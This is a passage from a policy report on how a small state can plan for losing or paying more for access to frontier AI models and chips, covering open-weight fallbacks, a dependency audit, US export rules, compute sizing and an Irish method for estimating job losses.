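Price is the least dramatic of the other routes and may be the most likely. A state becomes more sensitive to price as it gives AI more of the work. Labs charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. GPT-5.6 Sol costs $5 per million tokens it reads and $30 per million it writes. Suppose the example state's tax office uses Sol to check a million returns a year, reading 20,000 tokens and writing 2,000 for each. That costs 16 cents a return, or $160,000 a year, so tripling the price would barely affect the state's budget. But an AI agent that investigates each return, looks up other records and checks its own work might use 50 times as many tokens. The annual bill would then be $8 million, and tripling the price would add $16 million.

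The price of a given level of ability has been falling. OpenAI's mid-range Terra performs about as well as the earlier GPT-5.5 at half the cost. A government that needs only last year's abilities will probably pay less each year, but one that needs the best model remains exposed to price increases.

When capacity is scarce, users may have to pay more or wait. When Fable returned, subscribers could use it for at most half of their weekly allowance, and after a week they had to buy credits. OpenAI planned to release a much faster version of Sol in July, but only to selected customers until it had more capacity. A lab that has to choose between customers will tend to favour the largest, so a country whose government spends €12 million a year is unlikely to get priority.

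Either the developer or the country itself can cause a regional block. A developer may leave out a country for legal or security reasons, as with the coding tool that is unavailable in Hong Kong, or because complying with local rules costs more than the market is worth. In spring 2023, ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. Italy has nearly 60 million people, so OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to satisfy the regulator quickly, whereas a country of 2 million might have waited longer for access to return.

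A supplier can also fail. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, and Woodward and Rogoyski consider the labs commercially fragile because they borrow far more than they earn. They expect that another company would buy a failing lab. The models would then probably stay available, but prices and the pace of development could change. Scenario writers can therefore treat a lab's failure mainly as a change in price, with perhaps a few weeks of disruption.

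The last route concerns the fallback, open-weight models. Most of the best ones are Chinese, and Beijing could limit future releases, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. It could not recall existing models. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the parameters. But downloaded models would fall further behind as frontier models improved. If Chinese releases stopped in January 2027 with open-weight models six months behind the frontier, and nobody else released better ones, the fallback would be 30 months behind by January 2029.

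### How far behind open-weight models are

The most careful recent comparison of open-weight and closed models covers only cybersecurity. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, the most capable open-weight model at the time. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it clearly beat earlier open-weight models but was still well behind the best closed ones. In a simulated break-in to a weakly defended company network, Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. Kimi K3 never succeeded on the hardest part of a separate test, where the best closed models succeeded about half the time.

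The closed models ran without their usual safeguards, so the comparison is with versions that ordinary customers cannot buy. The results don't show the lag in months, but another exercise allows a rough estimate. In March, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best public model of early 2026 could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company. In July, Kimi K3 completed slightly more than half of its simulation on average. If the two exercises are about equally hard, open-weight models were roughly six months behind the best public models. They were further behind Mythos, which the public could not use.

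The gap is probably smaller for ordinary work. Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models account for about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to many models. Their share was under 2% in late 2024. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, and large firms mostly buy directly from the labs, so the figure overstates the Chinese share of the whole market. Still, these developers usually choose Chinese models even though they could easily switch to American ones.

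The example state could plan with a lag of six months as its small frontier premium and the UK scenarios' 18 months as its large one. It should measure the lag in its own language separately, since a model that does well in English may be much worse at writing to taxpayers in Estonian or Maltese. It also needs somewhere to run the model. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary office server has.

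### Are substitutes good enough?

Allas argues that countries usually have substitutes and describes four kinds. A buyer can use a similar product, make the same thing by another method, go back to older technology or rebuild the industry at home. For example, synthetic vanillin would replace most of Madagascar's vanilla, and drivers in London could use a paper street atlas. In June, the first three kinds worked for most Fable users, who could switch to a rival's model, use ordinary software or go back to the older Anthropic models, which had been the company's best until three days earlier.

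Allas also cites a McKinsey Global Institute finding that other supplier countries exist for three-quarters of the trade that a few suppliers dominate. Frontier AI looks more like the remaining quarter, because nearly all of it comes from two countries. This makes the fallback more important, but doesn't mean it is a bad option.

The case against relying on substitutes for frontier models is strongest in fields like cybersecurity, where attackers' capabilities determine how good a defence must be. Woodward and Rogoyski say a state without access is like an organisation that runs old systems on a small budget and faces stronger attackers without stronger defences. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* describes other countries as choosing between models they could lose at any time and open models that are a step behind and carry extra risks.

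Two things reduce the danger. Most successful attacks still exploit basic failings such as default passwords and missing updates, which a government can fix without AI. A small state also benefits when others have access to the models. Anthropic's first 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and everyone who uses the affected software can install the fixes. This benefit doesn't extend to the example state's own land registry or tax system, which nobody abroad will be scanning.

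Competition can also increase the harm from lacking access to the best model. Suppose an accounting firm in the example state uses an open-weight model and bids for a job against foreign rivals that use the best one. The job takes 110 hours with the open-weight model and 100 with the best, at €60 an hour, so it would cost the firm €6,600 and its rivals €6,000. The firm could lose the whole contract because of this 10% gap, while a ministry with the same gap would spend 10% more time on the work.

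The gap between frontier models and their substitutes is also likely to grow as restrictions on access tighten. This happens in the Chokepoint World that Winter-Levy and colleagues describe, where models have cyber and military abilities far beyond those of Mythos. A country would lose access just when the substitutes were furthest behind, so their being good enough in June 2026 is only weak evidence that they would be good enough in 2029.

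### A dependency audit

Since the answer varies by use, a government has to go through its services one at a time. A dependency audit is a table with one row per service and six columns:

- **Service:** what the public or the ministry would lose, such as hospital appointments. "The chatbot" is too vague.
- **Model:** the exact model and version, including any that runs inside other software.
- **Supplier:** everyone in the chain, from the lab to the local reseller.
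- **Legal jurisdiction:** each government that could order someone in that chain to stop.
- **Tolerable outage:** how long the service can run without the model before it causes serious harm. The head of the service should set this, not the IT department.
- **Tested replacement:** what takes over, how well it did on real cases and how long the switch takes.

Filling in the model and supplier columns usually takes the most work. A hospital may have bought its booking system from a local company without knowing that the system sends every request to an American lab. The government should ask all its software suppliers in writing which AI models their products use and who supplies them.

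Here are three rows for the example state, with invented test results:

| Service | Model | Supplier | Legal jurisdiction | Tolerable outage | Tested replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital appointments | Frontier model inside a booking system | Local software company, which buys from a US lab | United States and the example state | 4 hours | Telephone desk, ready in 1 hour; booked 7,000 of the usual 10,000 appointments in a one-day drill |
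| Checking tax returns | Frontier model | US lab, through a US cloud company | United States | 30 days | Open-weight model on government servers, ready in 10 days; caught 94% of the errors that the frontier model caught |
| Scanning government software for flaws | Frontier model for approved organisations only | US lab | United States | 7 days | None good enough; an open-weight model found 55% of the flaws |

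The tax office is well prepared, because it can switch to its backup in a third of the time it can wait and would lose little accuracy. The hospitals can switch to their telephone desk quickly enough, but it would leave 3,000 people a day without an appointment. Over the 12 working days of the June withdrawal, the backlog would have reached 36,000. The hospitals need more staff on call, or an open-weight model in the booking system.

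The software scanners have no adequate replacement, and the government might not be able to buy one even if it had the money. The security argument applies in full to these scanners, and the government has the most to gain from negotiating access to them. Until it gets access, it should assume that its systems still contain the flaws its fallback misses, and keep the most sensitive systems off the internet where it can.

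Reading down the columns shows that all three services depend on the United States. A contract with a second American lab would have been enough in June, because OpenAI's existing models stayed on sale, but it would not have been enough if the order had applied to every American lab. The government should also check whether several services plan to fall back on the same servers or staff, since they would all need them in the same week after such an order. It should repeat the tests at least once a year, because the models change and the people who remember how to do the work by hand retire.

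### Four access levels

The audit covers individual services, but a scenario needs a simpler description of what the whole country can use. Four levels are enough:

| Access level | What it means | Duration in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Any firm or ministry can buy the best public models at about today's prices, within a few weeks of their American release | The whole period to 2030 |
| Restricted to approved users | Only organisations that the lab or its government accepts can use the best models; everyone else has older or open-weight ones | 12 months |
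| Too expensive for most | The best models are on sale to everyone at about ten times today's price | 24 months |
| Withdrawn | Nobody in the country can use the best models from any American lab; downloaded models still work | 6 months |

The durations are judgements partly guided by evidence. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, after which restricting one lab's model would matter less. For high prices, 24 months allows 18 for cheap models to reach the abilities that had become too expensive, and six more for the government to test and buy them. Withdrawal lasts much longer here than it did in June because the next order might affect only foreigners. Six months is also too long for ministries to get by on overtime.

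The AI assistants for the example state's 50,000 officials show what each level of access would cost. With open access at €20 a month, they produce a net gain of €78 million a year. Suppose that restricted access covers only the 10,000 officials who save the most time, and that the government keeps paying for the same 10,000 when the price rises to €200. Suppose also that an open-weight assistant would save 80% as much time as the frontier one and cost €20 a month to run.

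| Access level | Loss without a fallback | Loss with an open-weight fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted, 12 months | €26 million | €7 million |
| Too expensive, 24 months | €96 million | €36 million |
| Withdrawn, 6 months | €39 million | €9 million |

High prices do the administration the most harm in total because they last four times as long as the withdrawal, but the withdrawal does the most harm per month. The open-weight assistant is such a good fallback that the government would do best to move everyone to it while prices are high, including the 10,000 heaviest users. These figures cover only officials' time and leave out missed hospital appointments, undiscovered software flaws and exporters' lost contracts, which a withdrawal would make much worse than high prices would.

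The level of access can change during a scenario, as it did in June when Fable went from open to withdrawn and back in under three weeks. Users can also have different levels of access on the same day, so the scenario should state separately what ministries, large firms and small firms can use. It should also state how much notice they get of a change. A price rise might come with three months' warning, but for a withdrawal planners should assume no more than the 90 minutes that Anthropic had.

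## Access to computing power

A country can use an open-weight model as a fallback only if it has chips to run it on. Chips in an American company's data centre protect a country from different risks than the same number in a government building. Governments often quote a single figure for their computing power, such as the number of AI chips in the country, which does not show this difference.

### Four kinds of access

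| Kind of access | Risk it covers | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Chips located in the country | A break in international cables; laws that keep some data at home | The foreign owner, or its government, can stop the service |
| Chips the state controls | A foreign lab or cloud company cutting off its service | Failure of a single site; chips age, and the state may not be able to replace them |
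| A right to rented capacity abroad | Shortages, price rises, or a power cut at home | An order from the government of the country where the chips are |
| Capacity to train as well as run models | Open-weight models that stop improving or are poor at the national language | Training at home still won't match the frontier |

A government can run a model (inference) on separate servers in several buildings, since each request is independent of the others, but training a large model requires hundreds or thousands of closely connected chips for weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski think states with little AI capability of their own could gain control over inference. The example state should therefore plan for inference first. At night, it can use the same machines to adapt an existing model to its language, which takes far less computing than training one from scratch.

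Chip sales figures are a poor guide to a country's access to computing power. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales in 2025, but only 1% of the chips are used there, according to Tham (2026) in *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Most of the rest went straight to other countries.

### US export rules since January 2025

Most advanced AI chips are American designs, so American export rules largely decide who can buy them. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted the world into three tiers. The top tier had 18 allies, according to The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). Five of them are small states: Denmark, Finland, Ireland, New Zealand and Norway. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

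Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains that every other country was in the middle tier, where buyers would have faced caps and conditions on access to the best chips. It also points out that the tiers split the EU's internal market. Finland, for example, was in the top tier, while Estonia was in the middle one.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls*, the cap for buyers without special authorisation was 50,000 chips per country, which an agreement with Washington could double. The White House said at the time that orders of up to about 1,700 chips would need no licence and would not count towards the cap. The cap would therefore have limited a country that wanted to host huge data centres but hardly affected a government that wanted a fallback.

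The caps never took effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the framework and not enforce it. On the same day, it warned that using certain Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend, could breach US export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. A small state that buys Huawei chips to reduce its dependence on Washington may therefore still face restrictions under US law.

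The Bureau of Industry and Security formally ended the framework 18 months later with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. Until then, a Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could usually rent them in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that this was possible because the official opinions that exempted remote use of software from export controls also exempted rented computing.

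The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s, which is very few by the standards of commercial data centres.

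Sites that share work over a network count as one, so an owner cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among several of them. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such a customer after buying the chips.

### What the November rule means for hosting countries

Suppose a company runs 20,000 H100s in the example state and rents 2,000 of them to a firm with a Chinese parent. The state is not on any American list, but the company needs a licence by mid-February 2027 to keep serving that customer. If it continues without one, it may be unable to buy more chips for the other nine-tenths of its business. Most owners would probably drop the customer. Countries that hoped to attract data centres by serving Chinese firms can expect less investment.

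The US government says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and the penalties it lists include import restrictions and new licence requirements for chips. A small state therefore needs officials who can find out who ultimately uses the computers on its territory. This would add noticeably to the workload of the example state, which has only about 50 officials working on AI.

The rule is stricter for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where buyers now need a licence for advanced chips regardless of who their customers are. The US commerce secretary can add other countries to this list. The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for countries in several US export control groups, which have long included small states such as Moldova and Kuwait.

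However, companies with an American parent don't need this licence in the five named countries if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. Google can therefore bring these chips into Singapore more easily than a Singaporean company or the government can buy them. It is now easier for a country on the list to host chips owned by American companies than to get chips it controls.

Singapore has offered to co-operate. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the government could facilitate American checks on how companies use their chips, as it did in June 2025 when US officials inspected Megaspeed, a data-centre company. Singapore and the United States have also agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access", according to Tham. Wong expects to manage the loss of trade in chips that pass through Singapore only on paper, and is more concerned about chips that companies there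 use. South-east Asia as a whole has more at stake because the rule could end its data-centre boom, Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*.

The rule could also make open-weight models a worse fallback, because Chinese labs that rely on chips rented abroad may now develop them more slowly. Within a year or two, this could affect even a small state with no data centres and no Chinese customers.

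### What small states have obtained

Small European states have mostly gained access to supercomputers by sharing them. LUMI, in the Finnish town of Kajaani, has 11,912 AMD chips and a budget of about €202 million. The EU's EuroHPC programme paid half, Finland paid a quarter, and a group of other countries, including Estonia and Iceland, paid the rest. EuroHPC allocates half of the machine's time, and the countries divide the other half according to what they paid. A country that contributed €2 million would therefore get about 1% of the machine's time, the equivalent of 119 chips.

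Luxembourg's MeluXina is much smaller, with 800 Nvidia chips for AI work. A state-owned company runs it, and EuroHPC paid about a third of the cost in return for a similar share of its computing time. In December 2024, the EU chose both countries to host "AI factories", which combine supercomputers with expert help for start-ups, small firms and researchers. Chatham House puts EU investment in this network at €20 billion, about 5% of the $500 billion announced for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project.

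Shared supercomputers are good value for research and for adapting models, but they are poorly suited to emergencies. Users apply for time and their jobs wait in a queue, whereas a hospital's booking system needs an answer in seconds. A government that wants to rely on a shared supercomputer in a crisis should negotiate the right to interrupt other users' jobs, though its partners may well want to use the same right at the same time.

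Denmark has its own supercomputer, Gefion, which opened in 2024 with 1,528 H100 GPUs and cost about 700 million kroner (€94 million). Few small states have a foundation as rich as the Novo Nordisk Foundation, whose wealth comes from the drug company Novo Nordisk and which paid most of the cost. The state's export and investment fund paid the rest.

Foreign-owned data centres are much bigger, but they usually give the host country benefits other than computing power. Google owns a large data centre in Hamina, Finland, and agreed to give the centre's waste heat to the local energy company free of charge. The deal provides heating for homes in the town but doesn't give Finland any right to use the centre's chips.

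In Norway, the British company Nscale and the Norwegian company Aker announced a data centre near Narvik in July 2025, with plans for 230 megawatts and 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. OpenAI was to be the first customer and said that Norwegian start-ups and researchers would get priority. Microsoft later agreed to pay $6.2 billion for five years of capacity there. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI has recently started to distance itself from the project. Because a company that promises priority access can leave, a government should put such rights in its agreement with the data centre's owner.

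Iceland gave OpenAI high-quality Icelandic data in exchange for help with a model, as part of a partnership to preserve the language. Any state whose language AI labs' models handle badly could offer a similar exchange, though Iceland's did not give it control over chips.

Armenia, which has about 3 million people and a much lower income than the Nordic countries, is getting a large data centre from a private company, Firebird. The first phase was to cost $500 million, about 2% of Armenia's annual GDP, and Firebird planned for more than 100 megawatts in all. Nvidia is a partner, and the project needed an American export licence, which was granted in November 2025. Armenia will have far more chips on its territory than its government could afford, but their owner will decide who uses them unless the government has negotiated a share. Export controls can also cause long waits. Meinhardt and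 colleagues report that Kazakhstan, which is too large to count as a small state, faced significant delays in buying Nvidia chips for its first supercomputer.

### "Sovereign AI" products

Many governments buy computing power as part of a product that promises "sovereignty". Meinhardt and colleagues at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI reviewed the main offers from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI. They found that these products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on the companies that sell them.

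Nvidia's main offer is also called an AI factory, but it is separate from the EU's scheme. It is a predesigned data centre with chips, networking and software, usually run by a national telecoms company and sometimes ready within 90 days. By June 2026, Nvidia had led or supported such projects in 25 countries. A country can own the hardware, but much of its software will then run only on Nvidia chips, so switching to a rival such as AMD can mean rewriting a lot of code.

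The American cloud companies sell three types of product. In the simplest, the American company runs the whole service, but stores data locally and lets the customer hold the encryption keys. In the second, a local company operates the cloud with American technology. The third and most independent type is cut off from the American company's global network, and sometimes from the internet. Microsoft and Amazon promise to go to court against any order to suspend their services in Europe. HAI reads such promises as an implicit admission that the companies' products remain subject to American law.

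The companies have a reasonable case. OpenAI argues that most countries can't realistically build independent models, so they should aim for good access to OpenAI's models, adapted to local needs. With Nvidia's product, a government doesn't have to choose and combine dozens of components, which matters a lot to a state with few specialists. A large cloud company can also bargain with Nvidia better than a small government can. HAI agrees that many of these projects keep sensitive data in the country and give local developers their first real access to AI chips.

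Some kinds of dependence can also do harm faster than others. If Washington blocks sales to a country, a subscription may stop the same day, but chips the state owns will keep working for years. The state would still depend on Nvidia for its next machine, but it would have time to find an alternative. HAI's finding is therefore not a good reason to avoid American hardware. Before buying, a ministry could ask whether the system would run for six months without contact with the supplier, then disconnect it for a week to check.

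Meinhardt and colleagues recommend that governments keep their access to frontier AI while widening their choices, for example with open-source AI. Governments also risk buying too much computing power. Tabassi (2026) warns in *Is AI sovereignty possible?* that sovereign AI can lead to duplicated or stranded public investment, which would hurt most in a small state with one expensive machine. To avoid this, a government should work out how much computing power it needs before buying any.

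### Sizing a fallback

If the example state wants a fallback for all 50,000 officials, and each uses 200,000 tokens a day, including everything the model reads and writes, it needs capacity for 10 billion tokens a day, or an average of about 116,000 a second. But officials mostly work during the same eight hours, which triples the rate, and allowing for the busiest moments raises it to about five times the average, or 580,000 tokens a second.

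DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, reported in early 2025 that its service had handled about 776 billion tokens in one day. It used an average of about 1,800 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for China. That is roughly 5,000 tokens a second per chip, and at that rate 116 chips would be enough for the example state.

A ministry may not match DeepSeek's performance. DeepSeek's model had 671 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as Kimi K3. Its engineers were also very good at this work, and more than half of the text the model read repeated earlier text, so it took less computing power to process. If Kimi K3 needs four times as many chips and the state's staff get half as much out of each one, each chip handles 625 tokens a second and the state needs 928 chips, or about 1,000 with spares. This estimate is probably too high, because large models of this kind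 usually use only a small part of their parameters for each token and newer chips are faster than the H800.

Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for a large cluster work out to at most 1.8 kilowatts and $50,000 per chip. At those rates, 1,000 chips would need 1.8 megawatts and cost €43 million. Smaller clusters tend to cost more per chip, and at Gefion's price 1,000 chips would cost about €61 million.

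AI agents could raise demand sharply. In the high case, the 10,000 officials who benefit most use agents that consume 50 times as many tokens, while everyone else's use stays the same. Total use rises to 108 billion tokens a day. The state needs more than ten times as many chips if all the agents have to work immediately, but far fewer if much of their work can wait until night, because peak demand then falls from five times the average to twice the average.

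The annual costs below spread the purchase over four years and assume electricity at €120 per megawatt-hour. They include €2 million a year for 20 specialists in the base case and €4 million for 40 in the others.

| Case | Tokens a day | Chips | Power | Purchase | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: assistants for everyone | 10 billion | 1,000 | 1.8 MW | €43 million | €15 million |
| Heavy use of agents, much of it at night | 108 billion | 4,300 | 8 MW | €185 million | €58 million |
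| Heavy use of agents, all immediate | 108 billion | 10,800 | 19 MW | €464 million | €140 million |

The base case costs about €24 per official per month, close to the €20 assumed earlier for an open-weight assistant. Renting 1,000 chips would cost much the same, at €15 million a year. This assumes $2 per chip per hour, the rate DeepSeek used to estimate its own costs.

The state pays for its own cluster whether or not it loses access to foreign models. In the base case, the cluster costs about €58 million over four years. If foreign models were withdrawn for six months, the open-weight assistant would save €36 million of officials' time. That saving alone would not cover the cost of a cluster that sat idle until the withdrawal.

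The state could use the cluster for routine work every day, or it could build a smaller one. With 200 chips, it could serve the 10,000 officials who save the most time. This would cost about €18 million over four years, even with the same 20 specialists. In a single six-month withdrawal, those officials would save about €22 million of time, more than covering the cost. The state should also reserve some capacity for hospitals and other services that cannot wait.

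### Compute in the scenarios

Four compute variables belong in the country's scenarios. The values here are suggestions for the example state:

| Variable | Favourable value | Unfavourable value | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery delay | 3 months | 18 months | Outside driver |
| Price per installed chip | $30,000 | $100,000 | Outside driver |
| Export status | No licence needed | Licence needed, with no certainty of getting one | Negotiable driver |
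| Spare grid capacity in 2030 | 20 MW | 2 MW | Lever, kept at current policy; other users' demand varies |

How long chips take to arrive determines whether the government can wait until something goes wrong before ordering them. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI boom has already caused shortages of AI chips and memory. Suppose the state loses access to frontier models in January 2028 for six months and orders chips the same day. With an 18-month delay, they arrive in July 2029, a year after access has returned. Even with a three-month delay, the state would be without the chips for half of the six months.

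Price matters most if the state depends on agents. At $100,000 per chip, the state could still afford the base case, which would cost €86 million, but even the cheaper of the two agent cases would cost €369 million, or 0.6% of GDP.

Spare grid capacity depends heavily on demand from other users. A single 100-megawatt foreign data centre would use more than 50 times as much power as the base fallback. If it takes the last spare capacity in a suitable location, the government may have to wait years for a connection.

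Some of these values are likely to occur together, so planners should not combine them at random. If AI progresses quickly, buyers will want more chips, so delays and prices will probably both rise while agents multiply the state's own demand. Export status is likely to change along with access to models, because a US government that blocks a country's access to the best US models may also block exports of the chips needed to run the alternatives. At least one scenario should therefore combine withdrawn models with blocked chip exports, leaving the state with only the machines it already has.

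## Estimating the effect on jobs

A government that has secured models and chips still has to estimate what AI will do to its workers. In April 2026, researchers from Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute (ESRI) and its Department of Finance published a method for turning figures on exposure to AI into an estimate of lost jobs. Another small state can copy most of it. *Artificial intelligence and income inequality in Ireland* (Doorley, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026) scores each occupation's exposure, assumes a national loss of jobs and rise in wages, spreads both across occupations, and runs the result through a model of the Irish tax and welfare system.

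### The exposure index

The first step uses an index that Felten, Raj and Seamans published in 2021. It treats each occupation as a mixture of 52 abilities, such as oral expression and hand–eye coordination, which come from O*NET, a US government database. Gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rated how well ten kinds of AI, including image generation and language modelling, could supply these abilities. The exposure of occupation *i* is then a weighted average:

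AIOE<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> (A<sub>j</sub> × L<sub>ji</sub> × I<sub>ji</sub>) ÷ Σ<sub>j</sub> (L<sub>ji</sub> × I<sub>ji</sub>)

Here A<sub>j</sub> is the exposure of ability *j*, summed over the ten kinds of AI. L<sub>ji</sub> is how prevalent the ability is in occupation *i*, and I<sub>ji</sub> is how important it is. Suppose an occupation needs only two abilities. Reading has an exposure of 6, a prevalence of 4 and an importance of 5, so its weight is 4 × 5 = 20. Lifting has an exposure of 3 and a weight of 5. The occupation's exposure is (6 × 20 + 3 × 5) ÷ 25, or 5.4.

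This number does not distinguish between AI that replaces a worker and AI that helps one. A judge and a telephone salesperson both work mostly with language, but few people would accept a judgment that no human had made. Pizzinelli and colleagues therefore added a complementarity score, θ, in 2023. It is higher for jobs that involve face-to-face contact, responsibility for other people's health, outdoor work or long training. The adjusted index is:

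C-AIOE<sub>i</sub> = AIOE<sub>i</sub> × (1 − (θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>MIN</sub>))

Sewing machine operators have the lowest complementarity score, θ<sub>MIN</sub>, at 0.31. If the job in the example has a θ of 0.61, its adjusted exposure is 5.4 × 0.70, or about 3.8. With a θ of 0.36, it would be about 5.1.

Both scores rank occupations against each other and don't measure how much of a job AI can do. The widely quoted figure that 63% of Irish employment is exposed to AI is also relative. *The emerging impact of AI on employment patterns in Ireland* (Hrynczuk, 2026) explains that the Department of Finance divides occupations at the median, so about half of all occupations count as highly exposed by definition. The 63% means that Irish workers are somewhat concentrated in that half, and the figure would stay the same if AI became twice as capable at everything.

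The Department of Finance's *Ministers McGrath and Burke publish 'Artificial Intelligence: Friend or Foe' reports* (2024) has a more useful split, with 33% of employment in occupations where AI will probably complement workers and 30% in occupations where it could replace them. According to the same document, the ten kinds of AI it considers are all "narrow" and leave out newer abilities such as summarising documents.

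### The national shock and its distribution

Exposure indices can't supply a national total for job losses, so for the second step Doorley and colleagues take one from Briggs and Kodnani, two Goldman Sachs economists who estimated in 2023 that AI could replace 7% of US employment. In their scenario, workers who keep their jobs earn 2.6% more. The return on capital rises by 0.4 percentage points, a figure from researchers at the International Monetary Fund. Because the study assumes an initial return of only 1.005%, this raises income from savings and investments by two-fifths.

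The third step spreads the job losses over 39 occupational groups. Each group's index is an average of its occupations, weighted by their number of employees. The researchers rescale these averages so that the least exposed group scores zero. The loss rate is then:

Group's loss rate = national loss rate × group's index ÷ employment-weighted average index

The average index for Ireland is about 1.48. ICT professionals score 2.90, so they lose 7% × 2.90 ÷ 1.48, or 13.7% of their jobs. Readers can check the other rows in the same way:

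| Irish occupational group | Index | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|
| General and keyboard clerks | 3.83 | 18.0% |
| Customer services clerks | 3.10 | 14.6% |
| ICT professionals | 2.90 | 13.7% |
| Business and administration professionals | 2.43 | 11.4% |
| Sales workers | 1.90 | 9.0% |
| Teaching professionals | 1.11 | 5.3% |
| Drivers and mobile plant operators | 0.81 | 3.9% |
| Building trades, excluding electricians | 0.14 | 0.6% |
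| Health professionals | 0.00 | 0.0% |

The wage increase follows a similar formula, with complementarity in place of the index, so wages rise most in jobs that combine well with AI. The higher return on capital is the same for everyone with savings or investments, because the survey behind the model does not record what people invested in.

### Incomes, revenue and inequality

The fourth step uses SWITCH, ESRI's computer model of the tax and welfare system. SWITCH holds survey data on a representative sample of Irish households and applies the 2025 tax and benefit rules to each one. The researchers randomly pick workers within each occupational group to lose their jobs, recalculate every household's income, and average the results over 50 random draws. They assume that everyone who loses a job has been out of work for more than nine months and has used up the benefits that depend on past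 contributions.

High-income households lose the most. In the top two tenths of the income distribution, just over 5% of people become unemployed, compared with less than 1% in the bottom two tenths, where fewer people have jobs and those jobs are less exposed. Wages for everyone else rise fairly evenly, by between 2.2% and 2.8%. The second-highest tenth has the largest fall in income before taxes and benefits, equal to 6% of its disposable income. The highest tenth does slightly better because it owns most of the capital.

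Taxes and benefits absorb nearly all of the loss in the bottom two tenths and about half of it at the top. The state bears the cost of that protection, which depends heavily on the assumed shock. Doorley and colleagues ran 50 variants, with job losses of up to 10% and wage rises of up to 5%. Net revenue, meaning income tax and social insurance contributions minus welfare payments, falls by nearly a quarter in the worst case and rises by 14% in the best. The worst-case loss is therefore much less than a quarter of all government revenue. In intermediate variants that combine moderate job losses with similar wage rises, the average household neither gains nor loses.

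Inequality rises in every variant, even though rich households lose more on average. The Gini index, a standard measure of income inequality, rises by 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. If one of ten well-paid couples loses a salary and drops into the middle of the income distribution while the other nine get a raise, the group's average income can fall even as the gap between its members widens. Inequality therefore rises most when high job losses are combined with high wage rises.

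### The example state

To apply the method, the example state needs its own employment figures by occupation, which most countries can get from a census or labour force survey. The indices below are averages of the corresponding Irish groups, and the numbers of workers are invented:

| Group | Workers | Index | Loss rate | Jobs lost at Irish rates | Jobs lost with the total fixed at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
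| Clerical support | 120,000 | 3.17 | 15.0% | 18,000 | 16,400 |
| ICT | 60,000 | 2.75 | 13.0% | 7,800 | 7,100 |
| Business and administration | 160,000 | 2.46 | 11.6% | 18,600 | 17,000 |
| Sales | 60,000 | 1.90 | 9.0% | 5,400 | 4,900 |
| Teaching | 50,000 | 1.11 | 5.3% | 2,600 | 2,400 |
| Managers | 80,000 | 0.93 | 4.4% | 3,500 | 3,200 |
| Health professionals | 50,000 | 0.00 | 0.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 420,000 | 1.05 | 5.0% | 20,900 | 19,000 |
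| **Total** | **1,000,000** | **1.62** | | **76,800** | **70,000** |

The last two columns differ because the ESRI formula always returns the total that the planner puts in. If that total is 7%, a country of fishing villages would lose the same share of its jobs as a country of call centres. This doesn't matter in a study of one country, but a state borrowing the method should use the Irish loss rates and let its own total vary. Dividing Ireland's 7% loss by its index score of 1.48 gives a loss of 4.73% for each point on the index. At that rate, the example state loses 7.7% of its jobs because it has more office workers than Ireland.

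The extra wages replace less than a third of the lost pay. If the average worker earns €30,000, the 76,800 lost jobs paid €2.3 billion a year, and a 2.6% raise for the remaining workers is worth €720 million. Wages would have to rise by 8.3% to replace all the lost pay. The shortfall would probably be larger, since the most exposed workers tend to earn more than average.

If most of the government's 50,000 officials belong to the business and administration group, the losses estimated by the formula include about 5,800 of their jobs. Planners should list these separately because the government decides whether to cut them.

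### Testing the assumptions

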